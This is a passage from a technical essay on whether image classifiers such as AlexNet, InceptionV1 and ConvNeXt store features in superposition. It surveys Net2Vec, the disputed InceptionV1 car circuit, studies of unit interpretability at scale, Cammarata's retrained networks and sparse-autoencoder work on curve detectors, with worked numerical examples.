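Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, made a similar comparison for many more concepts. They used the 682 Broden concepts that have pixel labels and again worked mainly with AlexNet. For each concept, they picked the channel that best marked it out in the training images. They also learned a weighted combination of all the layer's channels:

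M = σ(Σ wₖ · 1[Aₖ > Tₖ])

Here 1[Aₖ > Tₖ] is 1 where channel k's activation is in its top 0.5 percent and 0 elsewhere, wₖ is the channel's learned weight, and σ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. A pixel counts as part of the concept if M is above 0.5.

On new images, the combination of channels did at least as well as the best single channel for 92 percent of concepts in the first convolutional layer and 76 percent in the last. High percentages are expected, because a combination can put all its weight on one channel and should do worse only when training goes wrong. Most of the concepts where it did worse had very few training images or were very small objects.

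In the last layer, which has 256 channels, performance at marking out objects peaked when 16 channels were used. The peak was at 8 channels for materials and parts of objects, and at 128 for colors. When the task was only to decide whether a concept appeared somewhere in an image, performance on most categories stopped improving by about 50 channels. An object therefore seems to need more than one channel but far fewer than 256.

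For dogs and trains, Fong and Vedaldi also found many images in which the best single channel marked none of the object, often because no activation in the image passed the threshold. These misses were not apparent from the channel's top images. Combining channels improved the scores five- to sixfold in self-supervised networks, which learn without human labels, compared with two- to fourfold in networks trained on labels.

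These measurements are old, and AlexNet is small by current standards. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) reuses the result, taking the 16-channel version as one of its baselines. In a newer but less direct comparison, *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) found that activation vectors were much more similar to concept vectors, which combine many units, than to the axes of single units. But this would happen in almost any layer where many units are active at once. If 64 units are equally active, the activation vector has a cosine similarity of only 1/8 with each of their axes.

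### Spread without superposition

A feature can be spread over several channels even when the layer has room for every feature. Suppose a layer has three channels and three features. Feature A raises channels 1 and 2, B raises channels 2 and 3, and C raises channels 1 and 3, all equally. Every channel responds to two features, and no single channel is enough to identify any of them. But the next layer can still recover A exactly:

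A = (c₁ + c₂ − c₃) / 2

where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the activations of the three channels. Similar formulas recover B and C, and they work whichever features are present. The tests of Agrawal and colleagues and of Fong and Vedaldi would both find that the concepts in this layer need several channels each. But there are only three features in three dimensions, so there is no superposition.

If a fourth feature, D, raises all three channels equally, D alone at strength 1 produces the same channel values as A, B and C together at half strength. No readout can tell these apart, so the layer can use D reliably only if that combination of A, B and C is rare. The layer now represents four features in three channels, which is superposition. The number of channels each feature uses does not distinguish this from the earlier case with only three features.

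Fong and Vedaldi learned 682 combinations in a layer with 256 channels, but this does not by itself show that the layer has more features than dimensions. One can train any number of classifiers on the same layer, just as one can measure how far a town lies along each of 360 compass bearings on a two-dimensional map. Many of the learned combinations also overlapped because their concepts are related, with a cosine similarity of 0.81 between dog and cat and 0.86 between wheel and bicycle. A network with enough dimensions for all its features might have just as much overlap between these combinations.

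Some concepts share channels simply because they share a visual feature. AlexNet's channel 66, for example, was useful for marking out sheep, horses and cows, and seemed to respond to the torsos of grazing animals. A single label can also cover several features. A classifier for cows might use separate channels for hides, horns, muzzles and pasture, each of which could be monosemantic. If so, the 100 channels in the table would be evidence about how many clues help to identify a cow, but would not show that the layer has a "cow" feature at all.

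Recent work on language models supports this distinction between spread-out and unreadable representations. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. The same may not hold in image models, but their finding shows that a result like Agrawal's is compatible with units that people can understand.

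Better evidence would be later layers that use a combination of channels as a single feature. The best-known possible example in an image model is a circuit for cars.

### The car circuit in InceptionV1

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues traced how InceptionV1 assembles a car detector from simpler parts, such as wheels and windows. Further on in the network, the detector's output excited a set of channels that looked like dog detectors, and did not seem to feed a better car detector. They concluded that the network was spreading the car feature across these channels to save space, and gave this as their example of superposition.

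The example was persuasive because the network already had a channel for cars. If it had never separated cars from dogs, the mixing could have been a failure to learn the difference. Instead, the network seemed to have formed a clean car detector and then mixed cars with dogs in other channels.

For example, suppose that four channels each respond to a different kind of dog, at strength 2, and that a car raises all four to 1. A later unit adds up the four channels, subtracts 3, and applies a ReLU. Its output is 1 for a car and 0 for any one kind of dog. The layer represents five things with four channels, although two kinds of dog together would also produce an output of 1. The network can recover the car feature only if a later unit does this addition.

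Cammarata, who found the circuit with Chris Olah in 2019, now says that "nothing reads that combination". According to Gao, the channels respond to symmetrical-looking objects that face the camera, including both cars and dogs, and were never dog detectors. As with 4e:55, Gao blames feature visualization, whose optimizer got stuck on images of dogs because the training data contains far more dogs than cars.

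Gao also reports that the car signal continues from these channels into the later circuits for both cars and dogs. The channels would then represent pose, which both circuits can use, and nothing would be hidden in them. Cammarata calls this ordinary generalization and composition.

The weights show that the car detector excites the disputed channels, and the two accounts agree on this. The claim that these channels were dog detectors depended on what people saw in pictures. The original account's claim that later units recover the car was an inference.

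Gao mentions gradient tracing and ablation in support of the new account but does not say which test supports which finding. Gradient tracing measures how much a small change in one unit would change a later one, so it can support the claim that the channels feed both the car and the dog circuits, but not the claim that they carry pose information. Ablation, which switches units off, can show whether the later circuits depend on the channels. It could also help decide between the two accounts. If the channels represent pose, switching them off should mostly affect the recognition of cars and dogs seen from the front. If they store a hidden car feature, switching them off should affect the recognition of cars from any angle.

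Neither test shows directly that the channels detect frontal symmetry. A direct test would need images of front-facing things that are neither cars nor dogs, such as owls or masks, and images of cars and dogs from the side. The claim that no later unit uses the combination is harder to establish, because it requires searching the weights of every later unit for the pattern. A single unit that clearly uses the combination would refute it.

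One reason to be cautious about the new account is that a detector for wheels and windows should respond to many cars seen from the side, which makes it a little odd that the detector excites channels that represent a frontal view. Other inputs may cancel this effect when the car is side-on.

If the disputed channels feed the car circuit, the circuit uses them when a car is present. The new account therefore holds only if the circuit uses them solely to tell which way the object is facing, and gets the information that it is a car from elsewhere. One could test this by blocking every other route from the car detector to the later car units. If those units could still tell a front-facing car from a front-facing dog, the disputed channels would be carrying the information that the object is a car.

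Even if the original interpretation were right, it would be weak evidence that image classifiers commonly use superposition, because it covers only one circuit in one network. Cammarata reports never having seen another such circuit, in *Zoom In* or elsewhere, and knows of no other published example.

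## How depth, width and architecture affect mixing

If networks mix unrelated features in one unit because they have too few channels, mixing should be worst where features most outnumber channels and should decrease when a network has more channels. Researchers have looked for this pattern across the layers of single networks, across networks of different sizes and designs, and in networks deliberately given fewer channels.

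### Later layers and wider layers

InceptionV1's early layers contain many units that people can name, such as curve detectors, but its later layers seemed to contain few. Cammarata recalls that almost no units in the last layer were easy to interpret, and Gao gives an estimate from the time of about 5 percent.

Superposition offers a simple explanation for why later layers mix more features. The number of channels grows from 256 in layer 3a to 1,024 in the last layer, 5b, but the number of useful features probably grows much faster. Edge detectors only need to cover a limited range of orientations, while a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes could use detectors for thousands of animal parts, tools, fabrics and kinds of scenery. Each of these is also much rarer than an edge, and in the toy models the rare features are the ones that share dimensions.

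However, depth changes more than the number and rarity of features. A unit in a late layer responds to a large region of the image, so the images that activate it contain more objects, and an observer is more likely to name the unit after the wrong one. Late units may also detect properties that are hard to put into words. Both would make later layers look more mixed even if every unit had only one function. The last layer isn't obviously short of channels either, since it has enough for each of the 1,000 classes to have its own.

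A more direct test is to widen one layer and leave the rest of the network unchanged. In *Network Dissection*, Bau and colleagues widened the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet variant from 256 to 768 channels. Accuracy stayed about the same, but the wider layer had detectors for many more concepts. Widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 channels added few more.

The gain from 256 to 768 channels would be expected if the narrower layer had too few channels for its features. But a layer with more channels also has more chances to match a labeled concept, even if its typical channel is just as mixed. Bau and colleagues also found that batch normalization, which rescales each channel's activations during training, greatly reduced the number of detectors without changing the number of channels. They suggested that batch normalization lets the network rotate its representation away from the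 individual channels more easily, which would mix the channels without any superposition.

### How well people can predict a unit

Larger models might be easier to understand because they can give more features a unit of their own. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested this idea on nine image models in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023). The models ranged in size from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network with 89 million. Two were vision transformers. Some had trained on about a million ImageNet photographs, and others on 400 million images from the web.

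The researchers recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks. In each trial, a participant saw nine reference images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it very little. The participant then saw two new photographs and had to pick the one that activates the unit more. The reference images were either photographs or feature visualizations. A unit's interpretability score is the share of correct answers, so guessing gives 50 percent. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units.

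All nine models scored about 80 percent when the reference images were photographs. Neither more parameters nor more training data raised the score, and most of the differences between models were not statistically significant. ConvNeXt and the vision transformer did worse than GoogLeNet, the oldest model in the comparison. Since ConvNeXt is convolutional, the lower scores seem to be associated with newer designs rather than with transformers in particular.

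Feature visualizations helped people less than photographs did, and people's scores with visualizations tended to be lower for more accurate models. Zimmermann and colleagues did not use visualizations for vision transformers because there was no generally accepted way to make them, so they compared transformers with convolutional networks using only photographs.

A score of 80 percent overstates how often people knew the answer, because someone who knew it in 60 percent of trials and guessed in the rest would get the same score. The main experiment also used the photographs that activate each unit most and least, which makes the task as easy as possible. Performance dropped sharply with less extreme photographs, so people had mostly learned what a unit does at its extremes.

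The score is also a poor measure of mixing, because a thoroughly mixed unit could score close to 100 percent. Suppose a unit responds equally often to two unrelated things, and the nine reference images are a random sample of what activates it. All nine would show the same thing less than half a percent of the time, so participants would almost always see both and could recognize either. If the unit instead responded equally often to ten unrelated things, the one in the new photograph would be missing from the reference images about 39 percent of the time. Participants who guessed in those trials and got all the others right would still score 81 percent.

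The flat scores still count against the simplest prediction, that larger models replace units that respond to many triggers with units that respond to one. If they did, people should have found the larger models' units easier to predict. But a model with more parameters may also learn more features, so its features could outnumber its channels by as much as in a smaller model. Testing whether extra channels reduce mixing would require knowing how many features each model represents, which this experiment did not measure.

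*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the participants with software that measures how visually similar each of the two new photographs is to the reference images and picks the one that looks more like the strongly activating set. The resulting score reproduced the ranking of models from the 2023 experiment, and the researchers confirmed its predictions in a new experiment with people.

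Automation allowed researchers to score more than 70 million units in 835 image models. Models that classified images more accurately tended to have less interpretable units, and the same trade-off appeared during training. This makes the 2023 result hard to attribute to the choice of its nine models. As a measure of mixing, however, the score has the same weakness, because a unit that detects a subtle property can be monosemantic and still be hard to predict from visual similarity.

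### Interference in very small networks

A shortage of room for features should matter most in very small networks. *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models* (Hollard et al., 2025) studied convolutional networks with under 1.5 million parameters, less than a quarter as many as InceptionV1. These networks consist largely of bottlenecks, blocks that save parameters by changing the number of channels, filtering the result, and changing the number back.

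Hollard and colleagues measure the overlap between two features i and j with Oᵢⱼ, which runs from 0 for features at right angles to 1 for strong superposition. They did not try to remove all interference because they thought that would reduce a network's performance to that of a linear one.

To limit interference, they added an activation function called SoLU to several existing bottleneck designs. Other researchers had introduced SoLU to reduce superposition in language models. It multiplies each value in a vector by that value's softmax, a share between 0 and 1 that grows quickly with the size of the value:

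SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Suppose one feature raises a single channel to 4, leaving three others at 0, and another raises all four channels to 2. Both vectors have length 4. After SoLU, the first becomes about 3.8, 0, 0, 0, and the second becomes 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5. SoLU therefore barely shrinks the feature concentrated in one channel but cuts the spread-out one to a quarter of its length. Training with SoLU should therefore favor features that line up with individual channels. Hollard and colleagues applied SoLU to each block's output just before the block adds that output to its input.

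They found that limiting interference can help very small networks become more accurate as they grow. They used the comparison of bottlenecks to design the NoDepth Bottleneck, which, according to Ivanov and colleagues, scales better on ImageNet within a tight parameter budget.

This is some of the little evidence connecting interference in real image models to performance, and it comes from networks where superposition should be common. But the overlap may partly reflect similar features, such as two kinds of stripe, rather than unrelated ones packed together to save space. Changing a bottleneck or its activation function also changes what the block can compute, so a gain in accuracy need not come from lower interference. It would also be easier to attribute the interference to a shortage of channels if it shrank as the same design got wider.

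### A modernized InceptionV1

In 2026, Cammarata trained a version of InceptionV1 with a newer architecture but the same training data and model size, to test whether the mixing in the original's late layers was inevitable in a network of that size. *AI黑箱要被AI破解了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet DeepTech, identifies the new design as ConvNeXt and mentions its residual connections, which add each block's output to its input. Cammarata judged 99 to 100 percent of the units in the new network's last layer easily interpretable.

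Cammarata's explanation is that problems with the old architecture made its later layers "overflow", and that weak interpretability tools made those layers look worse than they were. Engineers later changed the architecture of image models to help deep layers learn, and on this account the changes also happened to make the units easier to understand.

If the units were judged correctly, the classification task alone does not require a network of this size to have mixed late units, since the new network had to learn the same 1,000 classes from the same photographs with about as many parameters. Superposition would also have been an odd explanation for mixed units in a last layer with roughly one channel per class.

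Two networks with the same number of parameters can have very different numbers of units. A standard ConvNeXt block, like a transformer's MLP block, has a hidden layer four times as wide as its residual stream. ConvNeXt models with about 5 and 9 million parameters have 1,536 and 2,048 hidden units per block in their final stage, respectively, while InceptionV1's last layer has 1,024 channels. If Cammarata counted hidden units, the new network probably had more of them than InceptionV1 had channels, and the shortage account would partly predict its cleaner units.

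Residual connections could also relieve a shortage of channels. Without them, a layer's channels must carry both what the layer computes and everything later layers will need from earlier ones. Residual connections let that earlier information bypass the layer, so its units can specialize in what is new. If this is what "overflow" means, InceptionV1's late layers may have been short of channels after all, because they lacked residual connections rather than because the whole network was too small.

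The features could still be in superposition elsewhere. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that trained transformers compress features in the residual stream but not in the MLP's hidden neurons, because compression is needed much more in the stream and superposition in both places would create too much interference. ConvNeXt also has a residual stream and MLP hidden neurons. On this view, almost every hidden unit could be clean while the stream carried more features than it has dimensions.

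This difference between hidden units and the stream may also explain why Zimmermann and colleagues found ConvNeXt's units harder to predict than InceptionV1's, while Cammarata found them much cleaner. In convolutional networks, Zimmermann and colleagues sampled units from convolution layers, normalization layers and the outputs of skip connections (another name for residual connections). In common implementations of ConvNeXt, nearly all of these are as wide as the residual stream, and the wide hidden layer is not among them. They may therefore have tested mostly coordinates of the stream, or values close to it, while Cammarata may have tested the hidden units.

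That would not explain the low score of the vision transformer, for which Zimmermann and colleagues sampled only the feedforward (MLP) layers. A second possibility is that the two measures differ. Cammarata studied units closely, using better visualizations and examining their connections, whereas the participants on Mechanical Turk saw 18 images and had to choose between two more. A unit could easily pass Cammarata's examination and still score badly with the participants.

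ConvNeXt differs from InceptionV1 in its filters, normalization and activation function as well as its residual connections, so it is unclear which change made the difference. Adding these changes to InceptionV1 one at a time, with the number of units held fixed, would separate the effect of better learning from the effect of having more units.

### The same design at many sizes

Cammarata also trained versions of the new network across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that all of them are broadly legible. A small network uses one unit for many kinds of car, while a larger one has separate units for particular kinds. Cammarata concludes that networks with limited capacity learn coarser concepts instead of combining unrelated ones in the same unit.

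This is better evidence than the comparison between InceptionV1 and ConvNeXt, because the design stays the same while the capacity changes. It also covers object detectors, which are active rarely enough that the toy models would predict superposition. If small networks packed unrelated features together, some of their units should respond to both cars and parrots, for example. Cammarata did not find this as a general pattern.

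A small network may represent more features than it has units, even when each unit seems to detect a single sensible concept. Suppose three units detect boxy vehicles, open-topped vehicles and work vehicles. A jeep activates the first two, a delivery van the first and third, a tractor the second and third, and a convertible only the second. A later layer could use these three units to tell the four kinds of vehicle apart, as long as two kinds rarely appear in the same place.

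Whether this counts as superposition depends on what the network does with the combinations. If a later unit picks out jeeps from the first two units, and the network uses that later unit, then "jeep" is a feature with a direction that overlaps the others. If no later unit does this, the network may represent only three properties, which a person combines into a jeep. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* treats such compositional representation as distinct from superposition. Small networks have coarse units, but deciding whether this is superposition also requires testing what later layers can extract from those units.

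The small networks may also have lost the finer distinctions. Researchers could test this by training a readout for each kind of car on the coarse units, then checking whether removing the directions it finds changes the network's outputs. If the network still distinguishes many more kinds of car than it has car units, it represents those features as combinations of units, but if it doesn't distinguish them, it has dropped the features. The basic toy network of Elhage and colleagues similarly drops its least important features when they are too common to share dimensions.

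### Ten channels instead of 480

In the most extreme test, Cammarata cut layer 3b of the original InceptionV1 from 480 channels to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. According to Gao, Cammarata chose this layer because the network has no residual stream that would let a signal bypass it. If a shortage of channels makes networks pack unrelated features together, such a narrow layer should be full of arbitrary mixtures.

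All ten channels were interpretable, and each responded to a wider range of features. One detected curves and loops, and replaced about ten channels that had each detected curves at a particular angle. Two others responded to round shapes and replaced a larger variety of circle detectors.

This result looks quite different from that of the toy networks that Hamblin and colleagues reduced from twelve hidden neurons to six, in which unrelated inputs increasingly interfered with each other. The reduction here was also severe, removing 98 percent of the layer and leaving ten channels. Layer 3b normally detects textures, boundaries and eyes as well as curves, and any of this information that later layers needed had to pass through those ten channels. If networks readily formed strange combinations of features, one would expect at least a few here.

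Still, layer 3b is a weak test for superposition. Curves are much more common than dog heads or fire engines, so the toy models suggest there should be little superposition among them. This objection is limited, because a curve at one particular angle is absent from most positions in most images.

The similarity of the features is a bigger problem for the test. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* describes families of units, in which it is not unusual for a dozen units to detect the same feature in different orientations or colors. A network with most of its channels removed can merge each family into one broad detector and lose relatively little. In the basic toy model, by contrast, the features are independent, so no two share anything that a broader detector could pick up.

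Elhage and colleagues also tested correlated features, which tend to appear together. When their networks had too few dimensions, they sometimes merged two such features into a single direction that represented what the features had in common. Curves at neighboring angles are somewhat like correlated features because they activate many of the same inputs. A broad curve detector therefore does not clearly contradict the toy models, in which networks can merge related features as well as store unrelated ones in superposition.

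Convolution also lets the network represent information through the positions where a channel is active. On InceptionV1's usual input, layer 3b has a 28 by 28 grid of positions. A channel that responds to any curve will be active along the curve, and the shape of this trail shows which way the curve bends. Filters in the next layers cover several neighboring positions, so they can recover much of the angle from the trail. This may be why the ten channels could drop information about the angle.

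A harder test would narrow a late layer, where the grid is small and the features are rare and less closely related. A trombone, a honeycomb and a seashore do not belong to one natural concept, so a network with very few late channels would have to drop some of them, combine them across units, or mix them. The test would also need to compare accuracy before and after narrowing, because clean units in a narrow layer are much better evidence against superposition if the network can still do almost everything it could before.

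### How a unit could grow to cover several things

Cammarata's main alternative to superposition is recursive generalization, in which a unit that responds to one trigger comes to respond to related ones, step by step. In an example from a language model, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy".

An artificial example shows how this could happen in an image model. Suppose a unit starts with a weight of 1 on yellow, a weight of 0 on round, and a bias of −0.5:

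h = ReLU(1 · yellow + 0 · round − 0.5)

The unit outputs 0.5 for both a yellow flower and a yellow ball. If responding more to balls helps the network, training will increase the unit's weight on round. Once that weight reaches 0.8, a red ball gives 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The unit now responds to both yellow flowers and red balls, although the two share neither color nor shape. Someone who saw only those two triggers would call it polysemantic. The yellow ball now gives 1.3, which shows that the unit came to respond to both by gaining weight on round in addition to its weight on yellow.

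The ReLU may encourage this sort of growth. When an example gives a unit an input below zero, the unit outputs zero, and small changes to its weights don't change that output, so the example has no effect on the unit in training. The unit learns only from examples that already activate it, and these will often resemble what it already detects. This does not rule out chance pairings at the start of training, such as the incidental polysemanticity that Lecomte and colleagues describe.

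If features share a unit because of superposition, the network has packed them together because they rarely occur at the same time, and according to Cammarata, researchers learn almost nothing about features from knowing that they share a unit. Under recursive generalization, a unit gains new triggers in small steps, so researchers should be able to follow a chain of related triggers during training.

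Cammarata has looked for such chains. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture, which again produced messy deep layers, then picked out the least legible units and followed how they changed. They were growing into what Cammarata calls "reasonable, adjacent territory". Choosing the least legible units makes this a fairer test than choosing attractive ones, and watching them change is better than inventing a chain between two triggers afterwards.

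Whether a step is "reasonable" is a judgement. One control would be to shuffle the triggers of different units into false histories and ask people to rate each step without knowing which histories are real. If they found the real histories much more reasonable, it would be hard to argue that the features had come together arbitrarily, but the chains would be weak evidence if both kinds were rated about equally.

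A network can have superposition even if every unit developed by sensible steps. Its features are in superposition if it can still tell yellow flowers from red balls by combining this unit with others, and does the same for more features than the layer has dimensions. But recursive generalization does cast doubt on the idea that features share units arbitrarily, and that researchers must therefore separate them before they can learn anything from the units.

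### Who judged the units

The figure of 99 to 100 percent depends heavily on what counts as easily interpretable. Cammarata's own judgement of the units is central to it, and Cammarata also proposed the theory it supports. Cammarata calls the essay "an informal research essay and working hypothesis", but has put the retrained network online so others can examine its units and reach their own conclusions.

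DeepTech noted in October 2026 that nobody had yet independently replicated the essay's results. The next month's follow-up work studied MLP neurons in language models. It includes *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to the essay whose authors include Cammarata; work by Shone and Dunlap; and *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), which tested how many neurons a model needs for each token. None of this work replicates the essay's retraining of InceptionV1, its range of sizes or its ten-channel layer.

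Replication should be fairly easy, because networks of this size take little compute to train by current standards. The most useful version would show raters images that activate units from InceptionV1 and ConvNeXt, including images that activate them only moderately, without revealing which network each unit came from. The raters would write down what they thought each unit detects, and other people would use those descriptions to predict its response to new images. A mixed unit can pass this test if its description lists several things, so the raters would also have to say whether one concept covers them all. Researchers could then compare the share of units that pass between the two designs, and across the 300-fold range of sizes, without relying on Cammarata's judgement.

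## Dictionary learning on convolutional networks

If a network represents features as combinations of channels, researchers need a way to find those combinations without knowing the features in advance. Dictionary learning does this without the labeled concepts that Fong and Vedaldi's method needed. It looks for a set of directions, called a dictionary, such that each activation vector is close to a sum of just a few of them. Researchers usually use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network trained on the activations of the first.

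### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two layers. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a list of values, one for each element of the dictionary:

f(x) = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

Each element is called a latent. Its row in W_enc gives the weights of the channels that activate it, and the two b terms are learned biases. The ReLU sets most latents to zero, so f(x) is a sparse code. The decoder then adds up the directions dᵢ of the active latents, each multiplied by its activation, to give a reconstruction x̂:

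x̂ = b_dec + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training adjusts the weights, biases and directions to minimize

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity term, which penalizes each active latent in proportion to how much it contributes to the reconstruction, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The activation is multiplied by the length of dᵢ because otherwise the SAE could halve every activation and double every dᵢ, which would give the same reconstruction with half the penalty.

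The sparsity term keeps an SAE from simply returning the channels. In the earlier example, each of six features raises two of a layer's four channels equally, so one feature at strength 1 raises its two channels to 0.71. An SAE with one latent per channel can rebuild this vector perfectly, with a sparsity penalty of 1.41 (leaving out λ). A single latent along the feature's direction can rebuild the same vector with a penalty of only 1.

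This preference can also merge unrelated features into one latent. If two such features each have their own channel but usually appear together, using one latent for the pair again gives a sparser code than using two. A latent that combines several channels therefore does not prove that the network treats the combination as one feature.

The penalty also makes latents weaker than they should be. For one feature of strength 1, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2 instead of at 1. The TopK variant avoids this by dropping the sparsity term and keeping only the k largest values:

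z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

In a k-sparse autoencoder, the researcher directly chooses the number of active latents, k. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) sets k to 32. A drawback is that k is the same everywhere, so a patch of empty sky gets as many active latents as a dog's face.

### Applying it to a convolutional layer

The SAE treats the vector of channel values at each position in the image as a separate example, so layer 3b's 28 by 28 grid gives 784 examples per image. It uses one dictionary for all positions and gets no information about which positions are neighbors, so it cannot find a feature that consists of a pattern across positions.

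L0, one of the four main measures researchers use to judge an SAE, is the average number of latents active on one vector. A low L0 is only impressive if it is below the number of active channels, which is often small already. For example, the curve units in layer 3b are active at about 10 percent of positions. If all 96 channels in their part of the layer were like this, about 10 would be active at a time, so an SAE with an L0 of 30 would be less sparse than the channels.

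Variance explained measures how closely the reconstructions match the original vectors, where x̄ is the average vector:

1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

Dead latents, which never or almost never activate, can make up much of a large dictionary. Bozoukov cites a language model SAE with 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were alive.

The fourth measure is how much accuracy the network keeps when the reconstruction replaces the layer's activations at every position. One can scale this so that 0 percent is the accuracy with the average vector in their place and 100 percent is the original accuracy. If the original network scores 70 percent, the average vector gives 0.1 percent and the reconstruction gives 63 percent, the SAE keeps about 90 percent of what the layer contributes. This is measured separately from reconstruction error because the reconstruction may miss rare features that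 some classes depend on even when the error is small.

A dictionary with one latent per channel would score perfectly on variance explained and accuracy. These two measures therefore mean little without L0, and none of the four measures gives the number of features in the network.

### Curve detectors that no single unit provides

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton trained SAEs on the network's five earliest layers. From layer 3a onward, each layer has parallel branches with different filter sizes, and the network joins their outputs. To save computation, Gorton used only one branch from each of the last two of these five layers.

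| Layer | Channels used | Latents per channel | Latents | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | 2 | 128 | 0.0000001 |
| conv2d1 | 64 | 4 | 256 | 0.000005 |
| conv2d2 | 192 | 4 | 768 | 0.000005 |
| 3a (3×3 branch) | 128 | 8 | 1,024 | 0.0000035 |
| 3b (5×5 branch) | 96 | 8 | 768 | 0.0000035 |

Gorton took the vectors at ten positions in each ImageNet training image, favoring positions with strong activations because most positions show background and activate the layer only weakly. Training ran for about 500 passes through this data, or 5 billion vectors in total.

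The curve detectors in layer 3b are probably the best-understood units in InceptionV1, so the layer was a good place to look for features that single units miss. Gorton used a test from earlier work on those detectors that measures responses to artificial curves of many orientations and radii. The results are in standard deviations, which show how unusual a response is.

Some latents closely matched the known curve units. Others responded to orientations for which the family had no unit, filling several of the gaps between the existing detectors. This is better evidence than a judgement about photographs, because the test controls the orientation of each curve and measures whether the response peaks there.

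The result is consistent with superposition. If the layer had too few channels to give every orientation its own unit, it could represent some orientations as combinations of units, and the SAE would recover those combinations.

### A continuous variable instead of missing features

The orientation of a curve varies continuously, so the layer may not have a separate feature for each orientation. Each curve unit responds most to one orientation and gradually less to others. A curve whose orientation falls between the peak orientations of two units can activate both, and the relative strengths of their activations indicate its angle. Neuroscientists call this a population code.

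An SAE can produce a "missing" detector from such a code. Suppose one channel responds most to curves at 0 degrees and another to curves at 60 degrees. Each has an activation of 1 at its preferred orientation and 0 at the other's, and a curve at 30 degrees activates both at 0.71. With one latent per channel, the L1 penalty for the 30-degree curve is 1.41. Adding a third latent for the combination reduces the penalty to 1. An SAE with spare latents should therefore learn a 30-degree detector, and perhaps others at 15 and 45 degrees if the dictionary is large enough.

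The dictionary now has at least three interpretable directions in two dimensions, and all of them respond to real curves. But the layer represents only one angle and one strength, and it has two channels for them.

Simpler factorizations would describe the same two channels differently. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds directions at right angles that capture as much variance as possible. One of these would be the difference between the two channels, which tracks the angle. Non-negative matrix factorization builds each vector by adding up parts with no negative entries, and it would return the two original channels if set to find two parts. All three descriptions can be accurate, but they give different numbers of curve features because the methods select for different kinds of description. Neither of the simpler methods would find superposition here, and PCA can never find it because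 it returns no more directions than there are channels.

Other research gives some reason to take the continuous reading seriously. Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* notes that SAE latents for the days of the week form a circle in language models. Superposition explains why directions might overlap, but not why they would be arranged in this order. Goodfire developed block-sparse featurizers, which break activations into small subspaces instead of single directions, and found that most concepts in the vision models it studied were multidimensional. In a post on neural geometry, Goodfire still considers SAEs useful for breaking down activations, provided researchers remember that single directions may be fragments of a larger shape.

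Checking which units contribute to the new curve latents could distinguish between the two readings of Gorton's result. A population code is the simpler explanation if they are mostly the curve units on either side of the gap, while superposition is more likely if they are mostly units for unrelated things. Gorton reports that some previously uninterpretable units help represent interpretable features, and that the units most involved in five example latents, one per layer, were to varying extents mixed or only vaguely related. This somewhat favors superposition, but the new curve latents would need the same analysis.

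The size of the gaps matters too, because a population code is possible only if curve units respond at least weakly to the missing orientations. If none responds at all, the signal must come from elsewhere. Training SAEs of several sizes would also help. Under a population code, larger dictionaries should keep adding curve latents at finer angles, whereas with a fixed set of curve features, new orientations should stop appearing once the dictionary has found them all.

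### How mixed units come apart

Gorton also looked at how SAEs divide individual units. In the second layer, unit 44, which Olah and colleagues had been unable to categorize, was the unit most involved in a latent for brightness gradients. The SAE divided the unit into latents for color contrast, brightness gradients at various orientations, and complex Gabor filters, which respond to edges and stripes at a particular angle.

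Unit 376 in layer 3b responds to boundaries, with a preference for fur on one side. The SAE appeared to split it into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one at the same orientation. The original unit was hardly polysemantic, so the example shows that an SAE can make an already interpretable unit more precise, not that it can separate unrelated features.

The most striking case is 3b:359, a "double curve" unit that responds to curves in two very different orientations. Three latents had the largest weights on it:

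- a detector for curves in one orientation (the "left" curve)
- a detector for curves in the other orientation (the "right" curve)
- a double-curve detector that responds to both

The double-curve latent was a problem because it resembled the original unit. Gorton suspected that the SAE had not fully split the unit, and trained two more SAEs with stronger sparsity penalties. As the penalty increased, the maximum activation of the double-curve latent fell and those of the two single-curve latents rose.

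For example, suppose a left curve raises unit 359 and a second channel to 1, and a right curve raises unit 359 and a third channel to 1. If the SAE has a double-curve latent for unit 359 alone, it needs another latent to rebuild the rest of each curve, and the penalty for each curve totals 2. If it instead has one latent for the whole left pattern and another for the whole right pattern, the penalty for each curve is only 1.41. A stronger penalty therefore favors the split.

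The split is possible only because other channels distinguish left curves from right curves, so the result shows that the layer carries this distinction. It is weaker evidence about what unit 359 is for. Later layers might combine it with the other channels to detect left and right curves separately, as the superposition account suggests, or they might use it as a real double-curve detector, since a unit that responds to either side of a rounded outline could help recognize round things. The stronger penalty would break up the double-curve latent in either case, so telling the two apart would require looking at the weights from unit 359 to the next layer.

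Gorton presents all of this as an early report based on examples. Gorton believes the examples reflect a more general trend but does not try to establish this systematically.

### Features that cross branches, and later layers

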